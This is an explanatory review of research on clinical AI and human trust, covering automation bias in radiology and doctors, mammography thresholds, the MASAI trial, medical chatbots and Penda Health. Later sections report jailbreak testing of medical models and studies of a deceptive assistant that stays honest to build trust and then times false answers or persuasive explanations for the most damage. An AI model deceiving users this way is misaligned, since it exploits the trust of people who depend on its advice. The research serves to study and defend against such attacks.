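A later experiment found that experience gave readers stronger protection against false AI annotations. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. Some annotations marked harmless features of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

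Thirty readings per group are too few to settle whether experts are immune. The two tools also gave different kinds of advice, which may partly explain the different results. A mark on a scan directs the reader to a place they can inspect and dismiss, whereas a category for the whole mammogram gives them nothing in particular to check.

Neither experiment shows how often AI misleads radiologists at work. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion on nearly a third of the later cases, and no patient depended on their answers. If a system in real use is wrong less often, radiologists have fewer chances to learn its faults and could trust it more.

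### New scanners and old thresholds

Routine changes to equipment can also make an AI perform much worse. A typical screening AI scores each examination for how likely cancer is, and recommends recall if the score is above a threshold. A scanner's software turns the raw X-ray into the picture that the AI receives, and a new version that slightly changes these pictures can raise healthy women's scores above the old threshold.

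In north-east Scotland, researchers ran a commercial AI on past screening examinations from 2016 to 2019, using a threshold that the vendor had set in advance. The AI would have recalled 48% of the women, while the first human reader recalled about 5%. With a threshold that the vendor set for the local scanners, the AI's monthly recall rate was between 8 and 13% at first and then jumped to between 24 and 39%, on a different date for each scanner. The dates matched an upgrade of the scanners' software. The AI had not changed, and the human reader's recall rate showed no comparable jump.

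The vendor then set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. On 45,444 examinations, this cut the AI's recalls from 21,929 to 5,896, or 13% of the women. The AI would also have flagged fewer of the 303 cancers found at screening, 277 instead of 298, but still more than the 261 that the first reader had flagged.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found similar shifts with Google's system. On past mammograms from 115,973 women in five British screening services, the AI recalled 10.9% of those examined on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one from the same manufacturer. In 2023 they ran it live at 12 London screening sites, without letting it influence care, using thresholds they had chosen from mammograms taken in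 2016.

At one of the two London services, the AI recalled 11.3% of women and the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human rate was 4.7% at both. The AI's ability to rank examinations had not declined over the seven years, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. A new threshold can fix this kind of shift because the scores still rank examinations well, but it can't help if a new scanner makes the AI confuse cancers with healthy tissue.

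The second kind of failure would also be harder to notice. A screening service can see a high recall rate within weeks, but cancer is rare. Kelly and colleagues' 9,266 live cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, and even the simpler measures varied widely from week to week. The Scottish recalibration used over 16,000 examinations, including 200 confirmed cancers, and the vendor needed another 35 cancers to set the threshold for the upgraded software. A small service would take years to collect that many.

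Mammography equipment in Britain varies widely. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 systems, most of those in the national screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and X-ray doses. It did not measure how these differences affect AI performance. Most studies of screening AI have used one site and one type of scanner, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) points out, so they could not have shown whether performance differs between scanners.

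The Scottish and London figures are for the AI working alone. Radiologists might have dismissed most of the extra alarms, but this would have taken time. Even with a reasonable threshold, Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing one of two human readers with the AI would increase the number of reads needed to settle disagreements by 60%, though total reading time would fall by about a third.

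### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in south-west Sweden. It enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After the radiographer took each woman's mammogram, the image-storage system randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.

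According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI scored each examination in the first group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but readers were to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. The system flagged about the top 1% separately, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. Examinations that the AI failed to process, fewer than 1%, went through the standard procedure.

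| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. None of these 23 were of the lowest grade, where overtreatment is the biggest worry.

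Finding more cancers helps only if it prevents later harm, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given the saving in work, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio (0.65 to 1.18) stayed within that limit.

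ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports this as a 12% reduction, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* likewise announces fewer missed cancers. The trial supports a weaker claim. Its results are compatible with a reduction of a third and with an increase of 18%, so they make a large loss of safety unlikely but do not establish a gain on this measure.

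The rise in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. It comes mainly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other additional cancers would perhaps have been found at the next round, in which case the AI brought the diagnosis forward. Some might never have caused symptoms. Results from the next screening round should help to distinguish these two groups.

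#### Did the radiologists defer to the AI?

The trial's results look much better than Dratsch's experiment would suggest, partly because radiologists often overruled the AI. They were supposed to recall women in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues conclude in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women, that access to the AI's output did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, since the false-positive rate had not risen.

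That is reasonable evidence about false alarms, but automation bias can also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer because the AI gave it a low score. The false-positive rate doesn't measure this, but the data on interval cancers make a large effect of this kind unlikely, at least with this AI and these readers. Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once people come to regard the AI as safe.

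#### Attacks and new equipment

The MASAI trial included no adversarial attacks, and a rare attack would barely have changed its totals. If someone had erased the signs of five cancers from the images in the AI group, radiologists might have found 333 cancers instead of 338.

The sorting procedure also helps a forger. In the interim analysis, 30,464 women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them, about one in 5,000 examinations. A forgery that lowers the score therefore sends the image to a single radiologist who has good reason to expect no cancer. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly because they thought such expectations would reduce false positives among low-risk women. This seems to have worked well with genuine images, but with a forged one the same expectation would make the radiologist more likely to miss a cancer.

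The Swedish MASAI trial used one model of scanner, one version of one AI system and one reading centre. Lång and colleagues accept that technical factors will affect the AI's performance but think they probably matter less than differences between radiologists. The Scottish results are a reason to doubt this, because a software upgrade there roughly tripled the AI's recall rate but barely affected the human reader. MASAI used a different AI, developed with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, on scanners from several manufacturers. That AI may well cope better with such changes, but the trial could not test this.

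In London the scores came out too high, and the extra recalls were easy to see. Under this procedure, if a new scanner lowered the scores, fewer examinations would go to a second reader, and a hospital could mistake the further drop in workload for success. The trial showed a harmless sign of such a mismatch. The vendor had calibrated the AI to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one.

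The researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms to re-test later versions of AI systems against the known outcomes. This is a good check on a new algorithm, but every image comes from the same scanner model, so the collection can't show how an algorithm would perform with a new scanner. Several Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Lund University that starting is in principle just a matter of integrating the software into existing IT systems. But in London, Kelly and colleagues had to change the threshold within about two weeks of integrating the software.

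## Medical chatbots in examinations and in people's hands

Early-warning tools and mammogram readers use data the hospital has already collected, but a chatbot relies on what its user types, and the user then has to interpret the reply. About one American adult in six asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now score almost perfectly on medical licensing examinations, but those scores are a poor guide to whether these people get useful help.

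### The Oxford experiment

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems that begin at home, such as a sudden, severe headache. They included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, because real patients have to work out what matters. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on which of five courses of action was right for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the four doctors'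 combined list.

The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, completed up to two scenarios each between August and October 2024, which gave 600 responses per group. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

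The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition, model alone | Chose the right action, model alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out at a little under half of cases. No model made a significant difference to the choice of action. Across all groups, about 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

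The models alone identified conditions 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the people using them. But for a patient, choosing the right action matters more than naming the condition. The models alone chose the right action only 56% of the time on average, so even a perfect conversation would have left many people with the wrong advice.

### Where the answers got lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. So accuracy had already fallen by roughly 26 percentage points by the time the model replied, and it fell by at least another 34 between that reply and the participant's answer.

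To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

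The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Others gave too much weight to a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

As their extreme case of inconsistency, Bean and colleagues cite two people who described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. However, only the person told to seek emergency care had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign. The model may therefore have responded to a real difference, though the symptoms both users reported were alarming enough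 to warrant a follow-up question.

The second loss was in what participants took from the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate. When a relevant condition had come up in the conversation, participants included one in their final answers in at most about half of cases.

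Unlike the nurses and radiologists, who followed wrong advice, people here often failed to use right advice, although a list on which two suggestions out of three are wrong is hard to act on. Some participants judged the AI by its manner, and one explained a choice by saying that it seemed pretty confident. People in general also seem to find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In a study described in PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as answers from a doctor.

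### Why question banks and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used collection of medical licensing questions. The models mostly scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

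Like the exam questions in *ChatBench*, MedQA gives the model a complete question and a list of possible answers, so it leaves out both steps at which the participants' conversations failed. Some of the comparisons rest on little data (only six questions were about tinnitus, for example), so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, but the size of the gap is much less doubtful.

For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted the three models in a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. They also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one. Their scores for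 choosing an action only weakly predicted people's scores on the same scenario, and their scores for naming conditions did not predict people's at all.

The likely reason is that a simulated patient passes on the facts of the case more reliably than a person does, and in much the same way each time. Bean and colleagues only gave their simulated patients instructions, whereas Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on real conversations in *ChatBench* and had more success. That is some reason to think simulation could work for medical advice too, but developers would first need conversations with real people to train it on.

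### What the experiment leaves open

None of the participants was ill. They were paid £2.25 and read about the symptoms they had to describe. A person in pain feels the symptoms directly and has more at stake, but may also be too frightened to describe them well. The conditions were also common, and an ordinary web search works well for those, so chatbots might compare better with web search on rare diseases.

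All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Most tests of newer models on patients' questions still do not involve patients. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the highest proportion of acceptable answers to questions about breathing problems, but it and the two other models sometimes advised less urgent care than the case required. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also involved no human users. It examined a service that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026.

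*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes the use of such a system in a primary care clinic. But feasibility studies mainly test whether a system can run safely in practice. Finding out whether the gap has closed would require repeating the Oxford comparison, with a control group, on current models.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Access to a model does not necessarily help doctors, even though they should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the reply. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, found that giving doctors access to GPT-4 as well as conventional resources did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model did well alone.

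Training may help. KAUST's announcement of a research talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), attributes a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy to a course in AI literacy. But all 60 doctors in the trial behind that figure, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had taken the course, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the training from that of having the model.

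The same research group then tested whether trained doctors would notice bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

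| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37 points on the affected cases. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

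KAUST describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those doctors had error-free advice from GPT-4o. The trial therefore does not show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them, but not that training is useless, since every participant had it. As in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the planted errors were frequent, which may have made the doctors warier than they would be at work.

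Language models' natural mistakes can be just as hard to correct for. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors first diagnosed a case themselves and then saw a model's answer. When the model was wrong, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them its reasoning did not help. However, the model did not necessarily do harm when an answer stayed the same. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

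Evidence on how users' experience matters comes mainly from AI systems other than chatbots. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites an experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses assessed damage to the skin around wounds. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy, but staff with longer work experience were less susceptible. Tajima's own simulation suggests that an AI needs to be right about 89% of the time to keep inexperienced nurses' errors on complex tasks below 10%. That threshold is only illustrative, because the data on how people rely on AI came from online workers predicting the outcomes of speed dates.

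Doctors have at least worked with newer models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

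GPT-5 has also assisted radiologists. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, it was right on 76% of cases, working from image descriptions that radiologists had written for it. GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right on 27%. The model and the input both differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from having an expert describe the case.

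### Manipulating the advice

In those trials, the experimenters altered what the doctors read. An attacker can also target the model itself by pressing it to give answers it should refuse, feeding it false claims, or hiding instructions in a document it reads.

The first of these is called jailbreaking. Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, included it in a test of 17 models available in March 2025. Their 32 prompts were about nursing patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and some pressed the models progressively harder for unsafe answers. To pass the first stage, a model had to average at least 6 out of 7 on the safety criteria, with no score below 5. Eleven models failed, either because their advice departed from the evidence or because they complied with harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1, Perplexity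 Sonar, Mistral Large 2 and a small Qwen model complied even when the request was openly harmful, while Claude 3 Opus resisted every attempt.

In the study, 11 of the 17 models failed, which is not the same as an attack success rate, and newer models have since replaced most of the 17. The study did not compare defences, so it could help a hospital choose a model but not protect one.

Patients have little reason to jailbreak a medical chatbot and are more likely to give it false information that they believe. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, describes a study in which researchers gave many language models text with fabricated medical content. Sometimes the researchers only asked whether the text contained an error, and sometimes they added a fallacious argument, such as that a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience endorsed the recommendation. Earlier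 research cited in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that reassurance from family or friends can lead a model to recommend less urgent care.

That last kind of manipulation can happen without an attacker, for example when a user writes that a relative thinks the problem is only a migraine. Several of the Oxford participants did something similar by asking closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which narrowed the range of answers they could get.

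### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The strongest case for language models in medicine comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool checks the medical record as clinicians fill it in and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice they may open, and red for a warning they must acknowledge before continuing.

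Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that clinicians without it made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half, which left much room for improvement. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers worked for Penda and for OpenAI, which makes the model.

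Several features of this setting address problems seen in the Oxford conversations. The model read a clinician's notes, so patients did not have to decide which symptoms to type, and missing vital signs triggered a red warning. Clinicians also entered their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's feedback on it, the order that seems safest given the experiment with nurses. The model's instructions included local treatment guidelines.

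Penda had to work to get clinicians to use the tool. An earlier version, which gave advice only on request, was used in about 60% of visits, and clinicians often ignored correct suggestions. They also ignored suggestions when there were too many warnings, so Penda adjusted the warning thresholds during testing. The benefit grew after managers began encouraging use. Korom and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is uncertain which mattered most.

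A randomised trial at Penda's clinics had more modest results. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The assistant was AI Consult 2.0, according to the medical news site ReachMD, so it was the same generation of the tool. The odds that reviewers would judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the assistant, as were the odds for the treatment plan.

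Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. AI-assisted clinicians saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic but only 90 of 675 at another. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the assistant was safe and that any benefit to patients within two weeks is probably modest. The reviewers could judge only what clinicians wrote down, so better records may also have made the improvement in care look larger than it was. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not improve measurably.

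An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since so few of the warnings were bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to act fully on good advice.

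This is nearly the reverse of the trials with planted errors, in which doctors followed advice they should have rejected. That problem could also have gone undetected in Nairobi, because the panel reviewed only red warnings. If the model showed green for a wrong diagnosis, the clinician received no warning and may have felt more confident in the mistake.

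## Team experiments with a deceptive AI assistant

In the experiments with doctors and radiologists, researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. Someone who controls an assistant for longer could keep it accurate until people trust it, then have it give wrong answers when they would do the most damage. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that does this and tested it on 25 teams of three university students.

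### The trivia game

Each team played 25 rounds. The players first picked a difficulty level, answered a trivia question individually and stated how confident they were. They then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and each divided a fixed number of points among all three players and the AI. Points counted toward the team's score only if they went to a player or AI with the right answer, so the share given to the AI shows how much the players trusted it from round to round. At the end of each round, the players learned the right answer and their score.

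For the first 10 rounds the AI was honest and 75% accurate. The players' own accuracy in these rounds seems to have been only about 42%, judging by the paper's breakdown by difficulty, so it made sense to put points on the AI. In one early round, a team couldn't decide between Berkshire and Hertfordshire, and one player guessed Hertfordshire only because the AI had picked it. For the last 15 rounds, one of two attacking programs chose the AI's answers without the players' knowledge.

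### How the attacker chose its moments

The attacker knew the right answer and saw the players' answers before giving its own. When all three players were right, it agreed with them, and when all three were wrong, it also gave a wrong answer. It could choose between a right and a wrong answer only when some players were right and others wrong. If it chose a wrong answer, it copied the most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong in that round, so that the answer matched that of someone the others had reason to believe.

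The program chose between a true and a false answer using model-based reinforcement learning, which means it planned ahead with a model of how the players would react. It estimated how each answer would change their trust and affect later rounds, then gave the one with the greater predicted harm to the team.

Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. The learned model was a small neural network that predicted how players would allocate their points, mainly from how often each teammate had been right in the last five rounds. The cognitive model came from psychological research and simply counts right and wrong answers. If a teammate has been right s times and wrong f times, then:

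average trust = (1 + u·s) / (2 + u·s + v·f)

where u and v are how strongly people react to right and wrong answers. (The full model then scales each player's trust in all the teammates so that it adds up to 1.)

An invented example shows the attacker's difficulty. Suppose u is 1 and v is 2, so a mistake counts double, and trust is the chance that the team follows the AI. After 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, trust is 9/14, or 0.64. One false answer lowers it to 0.56, and the AI then needs four right answers to recover the loss. Suppose also that the next question is so easy that the team would ignore a false answer. Three hard questions follow, which the team would get right alone but wrong if it followed a false answer.

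| Question | Trust, if the AI is false every time | Trust, if it is right on the easy question and false on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 (hard) | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3 (hard) | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 4 (hard) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Expected errors caused | 1.51 | 1.78 |

The false answer to the easy question misleads no one and reduces the later damage by about 15%. But if all four questions were hard, answering falsely every time would cause about 2.16 expected errors, more than if the first answer were honest. Answering honestly to preserve trust helps the attacker if a false answer would gain little now, or if one more mistake would make people stop relying on the AI altogether.

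### What the attack did to the teams

The 13 teams that faced the learned model scored significantly lower in attacked rounds than in honest ones (p < 0.01; chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time). The 12 teams that faced the cognitive model also scored lower on average, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The learned attacker did significantly more harm than the cognitive one (p < 0.05).

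That doesn't show that the better model of trust was responsible. The two attackers also had different targets, and the one using the learned model planned five rounds ahead, while the one using the cognitive model planned for the whole remaining game. In the version published in 2026, Musaffar and colleagues write that the cognitive model predicted how players rate their teammates nearly as well as the learned one.

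It is also unclear how much of the damage came from deception. The deceptive rounds are compared with rounds in which the AI was right far more often than the players, so teams would have lost points even if they had ignored the AI completely. Suppose players who are right 42% of the time spread their points equally over all four teammates, including the AI. With the honest AI, about 50% of their points go to right answers. Without an AI, 42% do, and with an AI that is always wrong but still gets a quarter of the points, about 32% do. Only the drop from 42% to 32% is deception in the full sense, where the team does worse than it would have done alone. The two drops could have been measured separately if some teams had played the last 15 rounds with no AI. Giving other teams an AI that made its mistakes at random would have made it possible to measure how much the timing of the mistakes added.

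Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because teams chose about the same mix of question difficulties before and after the switch, and their accuracy on medium and hard questions barely changed.

The players noticed the learned attacker and put steadily fewer points on the AI's answers (p < 0.001 for the trend), but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late, after significant harm. The more damaging attacker also lost trust faster, which makes sense because an attacker has no use for trust left over after round 25. An assistant that had to stay in use in an office for years would have to be more careful, and would probably do less damage per week.

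Players learned much less about one another. They did not come to favour the best player's answers or discount the worst player's. One explanation from Musaffar and colleagues is that when the AI sides with the best player on that player's bad rounds, it damages the player's reputation along with its own. It could also be that people are slow to judge their teammates, or that the players were too similar in skill.

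### Language models in the players' place

Musaffar and colleagues then had four language models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) allocate the points instead. The models received the record of who had been right, the players' chat and everyone's answers, but not the questions, which might have been in their training data. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams and the other three did slightly worse.

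The attack significantly lowered the scores of all four models, even though their instructions had warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, a warning the students never got. The attack also had not been adapted to the models, because the researchers only replayed recorded games in which the attacker had made its choices against the students. The two models that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, mainly because they had done best in the honest rounds and had further to fall. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may not be fooled in the same way.

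### When to attack

In the trivia game, trust declined gradually. Fan and colleagues (2025) modeled a sudden collapse instead. In their model, a person follows the AI as long as its recent record keeps their reliance above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. The person is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%.

The table applies their simplified formulas to a sequence of ten tasks, supposing that an attack always makes the AI wrong.

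| Tasks attacked | Share of final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| First | 19% |
| Last | 28% |
| First two | 19% |
| Last two | 27% |
| First and last | 29 to 35% |

A second attack straight after the first fails because the person has stopped listening to the assistant. Attacking the last two tasks does slightly less damage than attacking only the last, because the first attack makes the person wary before the second. An attacker with two attacks does the most damage by spacing them far enough apart for trust to recover, and the amount of damage depends on how quickly it recovers.

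The error rate with an early attack is 19%, slightly lower than the 20% with no attack, because the attack makes people stop relying on an AI that was less accurate than they were. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time and the person 80%, the early attack becomes the more harmful one. An attack on the first task then raises errors from 10% to 28%, while an attack on the last raises them only to 19%. The most damaging time to attack therefore depends on whether people do better with the AI or without it.

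No people took part in the simulation, and much of the result follows from its assumptions, especially the assumption that people notice an attack at once. The nurses and doctors in the earlier experiments often did not notice wrong advice. If people miss the first of two consecutive attacks, the second would work as well as the first.

### Driving people away from good advice

An attacker can also aim to create distrust from the start. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues tested how to make people stop using a reliable AI. They asked 225 online workers to identify birds in photographs as one of nine species, with help from a model that was 96% accurate. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's answer, and then gave a final one.

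In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five photographs so that the model named the wrong bird. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others they picked photographs on which people were likely to feel confident, judging by how much an earlier group of 179 people had agreed with one another. The next ten tasks were moderately difficult and had no attacks, and the model was right on every one.

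In those ten tasks, participants who had seen the model fail on birds they felt sure about agreed with it less often than those who had seen random failures (p = 0.031). They also reported trusting it less, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07). It made no detectable difference whether the model named a random wrong species or the one it rated least like the bird in the photograph.

The effect was small. The choice of photographs accounted for about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model, and it did not significantly affect how often they switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing. Because every group experienced attacks, the experiment shows that one kind of timing was worse than another, but not how much the attacks reduced reliance overall. Lu and colleagues then designed a program that estimates a person's hidden trust and decides when to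 attack. It outperformed simpler strategies on data reflecting real behaviour.

In the joint-accuracy formula, this attack lowers r1, the chance that people follow the AI when it is right, whereas the trivia attacker needs a high r0, the chance that they follow it when it is wrong. Lu and colleagues describe no feedback on the right answers, so participants presumably judged the model against what they already believed. They could spot an error about a sparrow they recognised, but not one about an obscure bird. An attacker should therefore make the AI fail on familiar things to get people to abandon it, and on unfamiliar things to mislead them.

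(People's attention is another possible target. Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2022), in *DDoD*, describe attacks that would make an AI unsure, for instance with stickers near a car's number plate, so that it hands more cases to human reviewers than they can handle. They did not test the idea.)

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

The trivia AI gave only an answer, but a language model can also give arguments for its answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker controls those arguments, for example by tampering with a clinical support tool's explanation templates or by using software that rewrites the explanation before it reaches the screen.

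The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the exam collection also used in *ChatBench*, together with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. A language model had written the explanations in 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and the researchers had removed the least convincing ones.

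In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

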